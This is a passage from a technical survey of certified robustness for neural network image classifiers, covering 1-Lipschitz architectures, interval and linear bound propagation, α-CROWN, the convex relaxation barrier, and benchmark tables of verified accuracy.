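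Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this mismatch. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length, so they stretch no direction more than any other, and a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. A ReLU between them still shortens the vector whenever it turns a negative value into 0. Many designs therefore replace it with an operation that preserves the vector's length, such as sorting the values in small groups.

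The LipNeXt network (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) applies this idea throughout. Ordinary training steps would spoil the orthogonality of its weight matrices, so training multiplies each matrix by a small rotation instead. The rotations are approximate, so once per pass through the data a correction moves each matrix back to the nearest orthogonal one. For its nonlinearity, the network takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

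Mixing information between neighbouring pixels is harder, since convolutions generally change lengths. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around at the edges, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and combines the channels with the orthogonal matrices.

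Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant, because the weights it applies to the input themselves depend on the input. Researchers have built substitutes that do have one, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Verified accuracy in the l2 norm

Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt with earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, including AOL from 2022 and BRONet from 2025. The CIFAR-10 results below show clean accuracy and verified accuracy at three l2 radii, in per cent. "Generated images" means the training data also included images from a diffusion model.

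| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

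At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies about 88% of the images it classifies correctly, and at 108/255 it certifies about 60%. The extra data seems to matter more than the new architecture. Generated images raise BRONet's verified accuracy at 36/255 by almost eight percentage points, while switching from BRONet to a LipNeXt of similar size raises it by less than one.

On ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reaches 41.2% verified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet, trained with generated images, reaches 40.7% verified accuracy with 86 million parameters, so LipNeXt's lead is small for a network more than twenty times as large. The gain is clearer at radius 1, where a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reaches 22.4% verified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the older LiResNet.

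The certified radius can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest adversarial example. Brau and colleagues explain why for two classes, where the score is a single number that is zero on the decision boundary. The radius equals the true distance if the score changes at the maximum rate of 1 all the way to the boundary, and is smaller if the score changes more slowly anywhere along the way.

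These l2 radii are also small when converted to l-infinity. On CIFAR-10, an l2 certificate at 108/255 covers an l-infinity radius of only about 1.9/255, and the l2 radius would need to be about four times larger to cover 8/255. This fits the remark in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that Lipschitz bounds are most effective in the l2 norm.

### What the bounds cost and when they are enough

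A trained 1-Lipschitz network gives a certificate with every prediction for almost no extra computation. Sources disagree about how much overhead constraining the layers adds to training. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) calls it limited, whereas Hu and colleagues call it substantial and say it kept earlier networks small. Their 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 17.8 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors.

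A Lipschitz certificate is guaranteed to hold only if its constant is an upper bound. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches the true value from below. Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Rounding can also invalidate a certificate. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found counterexamples to certificates that were correct for exact arithmetic.

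IBP can be enough to certify a network trained on IBP bounds. Gowal and colleagues checked such networks with IBP alone and then with an exact solver, which fell back on a looser method when it ran out of time. On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, IBP certified 31.6% of the test images and the solver 32.0%. At 2/255 the figures were 44.1% and 50.0%, so IBP alone gave a verified accuracy almost six points lower.

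When IBP alone is not enough, it can still serve as a first pass before a slower verifier. Kaulen and colleagues also use fast bounds to compare training settings, and leave complete verification for later.

An attack should usually come before any of the slower verifiers, because a negative bound doesn't show whether the input is vulnerable or the bound is too loose. Gowal and colleagues ran PGD on an ordinarily trained MNIST network with a clean error of 0.65%. The error rose to 27.72% at radius 0.1 and to 99.57% at radius 0.2. No sound verifier could certify more than 0.43% of the test images at the larger radius, so tighter bounds would have gained almost nothing there. On a downscaled version of ImageNet, PGD fooled an ordinarily trained network on every image at a radius of 1/255.

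The attack takes more computation than IBP. Gowal and colleagues used 200 steps from each of 10 starting points, or up to 2,000 gradient calculations per image, while IBP needs about two runs of the network. For a network trained on IBP bounds, it makes sense to compute the intervals first and attack only the images they leave undecided. For other networks, a short attack is the better start because it can settle many inputs, while IBP will settle hardly any.

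Gowal and colleagues also attacked an adversarially trained MNIST network at radius 0.2, and its error under attack was only 2.39%. They could not verify anything useful for this network or the ordinary one within their time limits. The ordinary network had almost no robust inputs to certify, but the adversarially trained one may have had thousands, and confirming this would take a tighter bound.

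## Tighter bounds from linear limits on each neuron

Linear bound propagation reduces the dependency problem of intervals by tracking how each hidden neuron depends on the input. It bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. This gives a linear lower bound on the margin, whose minimum over the input region is easy to compute. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), α,β-CROWN still begins this way and splits the input region only if that minimum doesn't settle whether the margin stays positive.

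### The triangle relaxation of an unstable ReLU

The weighted sum z that enters a ReLU stays between bounds l and u over the whole perturbation set. The output always equals z if l is at least 0, and is always 0 if u is at most 0. In both cases the ReLU is linear over that range, so it doesn't loosen the bounds. Only an unstable neuron, with l below 0 and u above 0, needs a relaxation.

The graph of an unstable ReLU runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The straight line between its two ends lies above it everywhere:

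$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

No other straight line gives a tighter upper limit. Any valid upper line must be at least 0 at z = l and at least u at z = u, so it can't drop below this line anywhere in between.

The output is always at least 0 and at least z. These two limits and the upper line form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. Ehlers introduced this relaxation in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), as part of an exact verifier.

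The triangle is tallest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the relaxation allows anything up to −lu/(u − l). This upper limit is 1 for a range of −2 to 2, but only about 0.1 for a range of −0.1 to 2. The relaxation therefore adds little error for a neuron that is almost always on or almost always off.

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program (LP), a problem of minimising a linear function under linear constraints. Standard solvers can handle LPs, but in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) judged it impractical to solve one for every image and every rival class.

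Faster methods keep the upper line but only one lower line, αz, with a slope α between 0 and 1. This line is a valid lower bound for any such α, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. Slopes 0 and 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* that their method, DeepPoly, doesn't keep both sides because the number of constraints could explode as the analysis moves through the layers.

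### Backward substitution, from the margin to the input

With one upper and one lower line per neuron, a verifier can find a linear lower bound on the margin without a solver:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, with the subtraction of logits already folded in.
2. Replace each unstable ReLU with one of its lines. If its coefficient is positive, a smaller output lowers the margin, so use the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, use the upper line.
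3. The result is linear in the sums that enter these neurons. Write out each sum in terms of the previous layer's outputs and collect the terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the input is left.

This gives a row of coefficients a and a constant b such that the margin is at least a·x′ + b for every x′ in the perturbation set. For a set of radius ε around x in the lp norm, the minimum of that expression is

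$$a \cdot x + b - \varepsilon\,\lVert a \rVert_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

The lq norm is the dual norm of lp. For l-infinity perturbations, it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, as in IBP's rule for a linear layer. For l2 perturbations, it is the ordinary length of a, because the worst change points in the direction opposite to a. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) prove in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that their procedure, CROWN, is sound for any number of layers.

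In the example network the margin is 2.5 − h1 − h2, and both hidden neurons have inputs between −2 and 2. Both coefficients are −1, so step 2 takes the upper line, z/2 + 1, for each:

$$h_1 + h_2 \;\le\; \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1 + \frac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3$$

The margin is therefore at least −0.5. This improves on the interval bound of −1.5 because x2 now cancels, but it still doesn't certify the input, whose true worst-case margin is 0.5. The remaining gap of 1 comes from the upper lines. At x1 = x2 = 1, for example, the line for h1 gives its exact value of 2, but the line for h2 gives 1 when h2 is 0.

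Singh and colleagues use the same two neurons to illustrate DeepPoly, and continue with a second hidden layer:

$$k_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), \qquad k_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 - h_2)$$

One of the outputs is k1 + k2 + 1. To find its upper limit, the rule in step 2 reverses, and positive coefficients take the upper line. The sum h1 + h2 is never negative, so k1 simply equals it. The difference h1 − h2 lies between −2 and 2, so k2 is at most (h1 − h2)/2 + 1. Substituting twice gives

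$$k_1 + k_2 + 1 \;\le\; 1.5\,h_1 + 0.5\,h_2 + 2 \;\le\; x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + 4 \;\le\; 5.5$$

The true maximum is 5, and interval arithmetic gives 7.

### The slope of the lower line

The first example uses only upper lines. The lower slope α matters in a second example, where the margin is ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2 and the single input x lies between −1 and 1. The ReLU has a positive coefficient, so backward substitution replaces it with its lower line αx. The margin is therefore at least (α − 0.5)x + 0.2, which has a minimum of 0.2 − |α − 0.5| over this range.

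Slopes 0 and 1 both give a lower bound of −0.3, which is no better than intervals and too low to certify this input. Slope 0.5 makes the two x terms cancel and gives 0.2, so the verifier certifies the input. This is the exact worst-case margin, which the network reaches at x = 0.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduces Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). Because the lines are parallel, a single backward pass yields the coefficients of both the upper and the lower bound on an output.

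Wong and Kolter derived the same lines using duality. Every linear program has a dual, a second program in which any permitted solution, optimal or not, gives a valid lower bound on the minimum of the first. They showed that the dual of the triangle LP has the form of a network very similar to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. It has one free number α per unstable neuron, again between 0 and 1. They fixed α at u/(u − l), so one backward pass through the modified network computes a bound without an LP solver.

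CROWN and DeepPoly set the lower line's slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. The slope is therefore 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 if it is smaller. For a range of −1 to 3, the triangle has an area of 1.5, the CROWN region 2 and the Fast-Lin region 3. The CROWN region is never larger than the Fast-Lin region, but in the example with 0.5x, Fast-Lin's parallel line gives the exact answer and CROWN fails to certify the input. If the margin is ReLU(x) − 0.9x + 0.2 instead, slope 1 certifies the input and the parallel line doesn't.

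The table shows the lower bounds that each choice gives for the three margins. The ranges here are symmetric, so slopes 0 and 1 leave equal areas. In that case, CROWN uses slope 1 and DeepPoly uses slope 0.

| Method | Lower slope | 2.5 − h1 − h2 | ReLU(x) − 0.5x + 0.2 | ReLU(x) − 0.9x + 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | none | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Fast-Lin, Wong–Kolter | u/(u − l) | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
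| CROWN | 0 or 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 |
| DeepPoly | 0 or 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Best possible slope | 0 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| True worst case | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

### Zonotopes, a forward version

*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presented DeepZ, which uses the same parallel lines as Fast-Lin but works forwards from the input. DeepZ writes every value in the network as a centre plus multiples of "noise symbols", each of which can be anything from −1 to 1. Shared symbols record how values depend on each other. The set of all combinations of values that these expressions allow is a zonotope.

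Linear layers act on these expressions exactly. An unstable ReLU needs one new symbol e, which covers the space between the two parallel lines:

$$h = \lambda z + \mu + \mu e, \qquad \lambda = \frac{u}{u - l}, \qquad \mu = \frac{-lu}{2(u - l)}$$

In the first example, x1 and x2 are themselves symbols, e1 and e2, and both λ and μ are 0.5. The hidden neurons become

$$h_1 = 0.5(e_1 + e_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_3, \qquad h_2 = 0.5(e_1 - e_2) + 0.5 + 0.5e_4$$

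The margin is then 1.5 − e1 − 0.5e3 − 0.5e4, and its minimum is −0.5, the same as before. The symbol e2 cancels because the two neurons share it.

On a small MNIST network, DeepZ certified as much as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster. Its running time grows with the number of unstable neurons, because each one adds a symbol that all later layers must include in their computations. On a convolutional MNIST network with about 35,000 hidden neurons, trained to be easy to certify, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 raised the average time per image from 5 to 17 seconds and lowered the share of images certified from 97% to 37%.

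### Ranges for the hidden neurons

All of these methods need a neuron's l and u before they can draw its lines. The ranges of the first hidden layer are easy to compute exactly because its sums are linear in the input. Deeper layers need their own bounds, called intermediate bounds.

Loose intermediate bounds enlarge the triangles of unstable neurons and make stable neurons look unstable. Suppose the second layer of the example contained the neuron ReLU(h1 + h2 − 3.5). Interval arithmetic allows h1 + h2 to reach 4, which gives an upper bound of 0.5 on the neuron's input, so the neuron looks unstable. Backward substitution limits h1 + h2 to 3, so the input is at most −0.5 and the neuron is always off and needs no relaxation.

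Fast-Lin, CROWN and the Wong–Kolter method therefore treat every hidden neuron as if it were an output. Starting with the second layer, they run a backward pass to get the range of each neuron, use these ranges to set the neurons' linear bounds, and then move to the next layer. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) describes the whole family as one algorithm with a setting for each layer. The algorithm is IBP if it runs no backward passes, and CROWN or Fast-Lin if it runs one from every layer. CROWN-IBP is a hybrid that takes less compute because it runs a backward pass only from the final margins and uses intervals everywhere else.

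Tang's algorithm also computes interval ranges and keeps whichever limit is tighter, because a linear bound can be looser than an interval. If a neuron's input runs from −1 to 3, for example, CROWN uses the line z as its lower bound, which allows an output of −1 even though a ReLU's output is never negative.

### α-CROWN: finding the slopes by gradient ascent

Since every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, a verifier can search for the slopes that give the best one. α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, introduced, does this for all unstable neurons at once. It starts from slopes set by a quick rule and computes the lower bound on the margin. It then computes the gradient of this bound with respect to each slope, moves every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound, and clips any slope that has left the interval from 0 to 1. (The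 formula printed in the paper minimises the lower bound over α, but the method has to maximise it.)

In the second example, the bound is 0.7 − α when starting from slope α = 1, so gradient ascent lowers the slope. Four steps of 0.1 raise the bound from −0.3 to 0.1, which certifies the input, and a fifth step reaches the exact value of 0.2.

The update is nearly the same as in a PGD attack, but it changes slopes instead of pixels. Unlike a failed attack, a slope search that stops too early still gives a valid but looser bound.

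Salman and colleagues showed that the slopes correspond to the dual variables of the triangle LP, so for fixed intermediate bounds, the best slopes give exactly the same bound as the LP. But α-CROWN can also tighten the intermediate bounds, because they come from backward passes whose slopes can be optimized by gradient too. Tighter intermediate bounds shrink the triangles in later layers. An LP solver can't do this, because the problem stops being linear once l and u become variables.

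Xu and colleagues illustrate this with one verification problem. The LP built on ordinary CROWN ranges gave a much tighter bound than CROWN. After some gradient steps, α-CROWN gave a tighter bound than that LP, and a new LP built on the improved ranges was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN. Tuning the slopes on a GPU can also be ten to a hundred times faster than solving an LP.

*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) reports that the α,β-CROWN team gave this as its reason for not using an LP solver to tighten bounds in the competition. The team did use an exact solver to find the ranges of as many hidden neurons as the time limit allowed, and used α-CROWN for the rest. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) still call linear bound propagation the basis of state-of-the-art verification.

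None of this helps the first example. Both hidden neurons have negative coefficients, so the bound uses only their upper lines. Those lines can't be improved, because they are already the best straight lines for the range −2 to 2, and that range is exact. The full LP also gives −0.5, and no method that relaxes each neuron separately can do better.

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces this remaining loss to the assumption that the inputs of a layer's neurons can take any combination of values within their ranges. Under that assumption, α-CROWN with the best slopes finds the exact minimum of any weighted sum of that layer's outputs. In the first example, the assumption allows both neurons to have an input of 2 at once, which is impossible.

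The problem is worse for l2 perturbations. The smallest box containing a ball in n dimensions has corners √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. For a layer with 1,000 neurons, the factor is about 32, so the lines have to be valid for many combinations that no allowed input comes close to producing.

### What the extra tightness costs

CROWN's running time grows like m²n³ for a network with m layers of n neurons. Carrying the coefficients of all n neurons in a layer back through one earlier layer means multiplying two n-by-n matrices, which takes on the order of n³ operations. CROWN does this for each layer and every layer before it, which gives the factor m². CROWN-IBP avoids most of this work because it runs a backward pass only for the K − 1 margins. α-CROWN repeats its passes at every gradient step, 200 times in the example from Xu and colleagues.

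These methods are still much faster than exact ones. Weng and colleagues compared certified radii, where a certified radius is the largest radius at which a method can certify an input. On small networks, Fast-Lin's radii were a half to a third of the exact values from Reluplex, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster. On larger networks, its radii were within 35% of those from LP-based methods, and usually within about 10%, while it ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. They also prove that, for l1 perturbations, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to come this close on every network unless P = NP. The factor by which the certified radius may fall short of the exact one must grow at least like the logarithm of the number of neurons.

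In the CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues compare the 0-or-1 slopes with Fast-Lin's on the same networks. The radii are averages over 100 test images, each checked against one randomly chosen incorrect class, and the times were measured on a single processor core.

| Network | Norm | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | l-infinity | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
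| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | l2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 1.8 s | 3.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | l-infinity | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | l2 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 12.6 s | 21.8 s |

CROWN's radii are 21% to 26% larger and take about twice as long to compute. But a larger average radius doesn't necessarily mean higher verified accuracy. The CIFAR-10 radius of 0.0017 is about 0.4/255, less than half of one step on the colour scale. With an average that low, at most about 5% of the images can have a certified radius of 8/255, even against a single rival class, so both methods would leave nearly all the images uncertified at that radius.

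### Sigmoid, tanh and softmax

Backward substitution works for any activation function that fits between two straight lines. The sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped. Where the curve bends downwards, a tangent lies above it and a line through the curve at both ends of the neuron's input range lies below it. Where the curve bends upwards, these positions are reversed. If the range includes both parts, CROWN draws each line from one end of the curve so that it touches the curve on the other side of 0, and finds the point of contact by binary search. Computing these bounds takes about 20% longer than for ReLUs.

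There are many reasonable ways to choose the lines for these curves, and Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, found that none is always best. They compared three tools on 20 networks. One certified the largest radii on 13 and another on the remaining seven, mostly by small amounts. They also give a small network for which lines close to the curve yield a lower bound of −0.079 on the margin, while lines visibly further from it yield 0.177 and certify the input. As with the ReLU slopes, the best lines for a single neuron may not give the best bound on the margin.

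Certifying transformers also requires bounds on softmax and on products of two variables, both of which occur in attention. *Fast and precise certification of transformers* (2021) extends zonotopes to these operations and reports certified radii that are, on average, 28 times as large as those of the best earlier method.

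## How a gap in the bound becomes lost verified accuracy

Write m(x) for the worst-case margin of an input x, and g(x) for the bound gap that a verifier leaves there. The verifier's lower bound is m(x) − g(x), so it certifies the input exactly when

$$m(x) > g(x).$$

An input whose worst-case margin is positive but no larger than the gap is robust, and the verifier still can't certify it. The loss is the share of such inputs:

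$$\text{verified accuracy} = \text{true robust accuracy} - \text{share of inputs with } 0 < m(x) \le g(x)$$

The gap usually differs from one input to the next, because the ranges of the hidden neurons depend on the input. Verification can also fail because of a class that is far behind the correct one. Suppose the correct class's smallest true margins over two other classes are 0.5 and 3, and the verifier's lower bounds are 0.2 and 3.5 below these values, at 0.3 and −0.5. The verifier fails on the second class, despite its larger true margin, because the bound for that class is too loose.

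### Ten inputs with different margins

In the example network, the margin is x3 − h1 − h2. The perturbation leaves x3 fixed, and x3 goes straight to the output, so an input with a different x3 shifts the worst-case margin and all the bounds by the same amount. The worst-case margin is x3 − 2. Linear bound propagation gives a lower bound of x3 − 3, intervals give x3 − 4, and separate logit ranges give x3 − 6. These bounds are therefore 1, 2 and 4 below the worst-case margin at every value of x3.

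Take ten inputs that differ only in x3. The network classifies all of them correctly before any perturbation.

| x3 | Worst-case margin | Linear bound | Interval bound | Separate logit ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 |
| 2.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 | −3.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| 2.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −3.2 |
| 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
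| 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| 6.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| **Share above 0** | **90%** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

True robust accuracy is 90%, but verified accuracy is 60%, 40% or 20%, depending on the method.

Reducing the gap certifies the additional inputs whose worst-case margins lie between the new gap and the old one, so equal reductions can add different numbers of inputs. Reducing the gap from 4 to 3 adds none, because no input has a worst-case margin above 3 and at most 4. Reducing it from 3 to 2 adds two, from 2 to 1 another two, and from 1 to 0 another three.

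*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared α-CROWN with the tightest linear program that relaxes each ReLU separately, using l2 perturbations and 200 images per network. The linear program raised verified accuracy from 1.5% to 9% on a small fully connected MNIST network, and from 0% to 10% on a convolutional one. On a CIFAR-10 network, it pushed no additional image's bound above zero, so both methods certified 24.5%, although as many as 47% of the images may have been robust. The linear program took about 0.3 hours per image there, compared with 5.8 seconds for α-CROWN.

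### Certified radius and the choice of radius

If x1 and x2 can move by up to ε instead of 1, all the ranges in the example scale with ε. The worst-case margin is then x3 − 2ε, and the three lower bounds are x3 − 3ε, x3 − 4ε and x3 − 6ε. Each method's certified radius is the value of ε at which its bound reaches zero. The original input, with x3 = 2.5, is robust up to a radius of 1.25. Linear bounds certify it up to 0.833, intervals up to 0.625 and separate logit ranges up to 0.417, a third of the true radius.

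A larger radius lowers the worst-case margin and widens the gap. The table shows the effect on the ten inputs.

| Radius | True robust accuracy | Linear bounds | Intervals | Separate logit ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.2, the loosest method gives the same verified accuracy as an exact one, and at 4 there are no robust inputs left to certify. Tightness matters only between these radii, so comparing verifiers at a single radius can make the differences between them seem much smaller than they are at other radii.

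In this network the gap grows in proportion to the radius because both hidden neurons are unstable at any radius above zero. In most networks a larger radius also makes more neurons unstable, so the gap can grow faster than proportionally.

### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 researchers had published many ways to relax a neuron. Salman and colleagues proved that all methods of this kind have a common limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier, so better ones can narrow the gap only so far.

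There are two ways to construct such a bound. The primal approach encloses each neuron's activation function in a convex region and minimises the margin over all values the regions allow. For a ReLU, the tightest such region is a triangle, and the minimisation is a linear program.

The dual approach can keep every ReLU exact. It lets a neuron's input differ from the value computed by the previous layer, and adds a positive or negative multiple of the difference to the margin. In the real network these differences are all zero, so the minimum of the margin plus the added terms can't exceed the true worst-case margin. This holds for any choice of multipliers, and a verifier can search for the ones that give the highest bound.

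Since this approach keeps the ReLU exact, one might expect it to do better than the triangle. In the example, let z1 and z2 be the inputs of the two hidden neurons, free to take any value from −2 to 2, and charge ½ per unit of mismatch. The quantity to minimise is

$$2.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2) + \tfrac12\big(z_1 - (x_1 + x_2)\big) + \tfrac12\big(z_2 - (x_1 - x_2)\big)$$

Collecting terms gives

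$$2.5 - x_1 + \big[\tfrac12 z_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1)\big] + \big[\tfrac12 z_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2)\big]$$

Each bracket is at least −1, and x1 is at most 1, so the minimum is 2.5 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. No other rates give a higher value. The triangle relaxation also gave −0.5, while the true worst-case margin is 0.5.

The two approaches agree because the penalties are linear. A linear function has the same minimum over a curve as over the smallest convex region that contains the curve. For the graph of a ReLU, that region is the triangle, so keeping the exact ReLU doesn't tighten the bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the two limits are equal for networks of any depth and for several activation functions, including ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. They also prove that a dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimum as the relaxed problem, so it doesn't give a tighter bound either.

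The limit is highest when every hidden neuron's range is the tightest that single-neuron relaxation can provide. α-CROWN can give a tighter bound than a linear program built on ordinary CROWN ranges, but it can't give a tighter bound than one built on the tightest ranges.

The theorem still applies to the single-neuron bounds in current tools, but it does not cover methods that relax several neurons jointly or split the problem into cases. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) cites the theorem as the reason for adding joint bounds for a few selected neurons.

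### The experiment on 1,000 machines

The theorem doesn't show how far the limit lies below the true value on a trained network. To measure this gap, Salman and colleagues went layer by layer, solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, one for each end of its range, and then one more for each rival class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time.

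They compared this best linear program with Wong and Kolter's bound, which needs only a backward pass with fixed slopes. They also used mixed-integer programming, which gives every unstable ReLU an on/off switch and searches over the settings. That method is exact if it finishes, but they stopped it after an hour.

The table gives results on the MNIST test set, under l-infinity perturbations, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Verified accuracy is 100 per cent minus the error rate that Salman and colleagues reported. The last column is the percentage of images for which neither PGD nor the integer solver found a counterexample, so true robust accuracy can't be higher.

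| Training | Radius | Clean | Wong–Kolter | Best linear program | Integer programming | At most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 98.0 | 64.9 | 73.6 | 86.5 | 89.8 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 98.0 | 24.2 | 34.3 | 51.3 | 79.6 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 98.0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 6.0 | 46.6 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 96.7 | 28.7 | 38.4 | 65.6 | 83.8 |
| Against the relaxation | 0.1 | 95.9 | 81.7 | 82.8 | 85.6 | 85.6 |
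| Against the relaxation | 0.3 | 60.8 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 40.2 | 40.2 |

On the PGD-trained network, the best linear program certifies almost ten percentage points more images than the Wong–Kolter bound. Integer programming certifies another 27 points, none of which a single-neuron relaxation could certify. A further 18% of the images remain undecided, so the barrier may lower this network's verified accuracy by as much as 45 points.

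For the ordinary network, the loss in verified accuracy grows quickly with the radius. Increasing the radius from 0.02 to 0.03 lowers the upper limit on robust accuracy by about ten points, but it lowers the accuracy that the best linear program can verify by 39 points.

The last two networks had the same architecture but were trained to minimise a loss computed from the Wong–Kolter relaxation. The integer solver finished on these, so its figures are exact. At radius 0.1, the Wong–Kolter bound comes within four points of the exact figure, and the best linear program recovers only about one of those points. At radius 0.3, the linear program closes nearly all of a seven-point gap, but the network misclassifies 39% of unaltered images.

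In a separate test, Salman and colleagues searched for the largest radius they could certify on ten MNIST and ten CIFAR-10 images. The smallest radius at which PGD succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius for MNIST networks with ordinary or PGD training, less than 1.5 times for MNIST networks trained against the relaxation, and 1.5 to 2 times for the CIFAR-10 networks. These ratios are upper limits on the looseness because PGD can overestimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The sample is also small.

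Salman and colleagues concluded that the barrier is "not necessarily problematic" for training networks with high verified accuracy, since training may produce networks on which even loose methods give accurate bounds. The barrier matters much more when certifying an existing network.

### Tightness belongs to a network and a method together

The two networks tested at radius 0.1 have the same architecture, and the Wong–Kolter bound gives them verified accuracies of 28.7% and 81.7%. Their true robust accuracies differ by only 2 to 20 points, so at least 33 points of the 53-point difference arise because the bound is looser on the first network than on the second. Because tightness varies this much between networks, calling a method tight means little without naming the networks on which it is tight.

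Newer verifiers show a similar contrast. Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025), in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection*, ran α,β-CROWN on 100 images per network with different time limits. α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases when its first bound fails, unlike the Wong–Kolter bound and the best linear program. The accuracies are again in per cent.

| Network | ReLUs | Radius | Clean | At most | Verified, 10 s limit | Verified, 2,000 s limit |
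|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 0.026 | 99 | 90 | 33 | 40 |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 0.035 | 100 | 94 | 41 | 44 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, adversarially trained | 16,634 | 2/255 | 78 | 62 | 34 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet trained to be easy to verify | 107,496 | 8/255 | 29 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

For the smallest network, half the images remained undecided even with 2,000 seconds per image. The largest network has more than 200 times as many ReLUs, but all its images were decided in an average of two seconds, although it classifies only 29% of unaltered images correctly. As Liao and colleagues point out, the number of neurons is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

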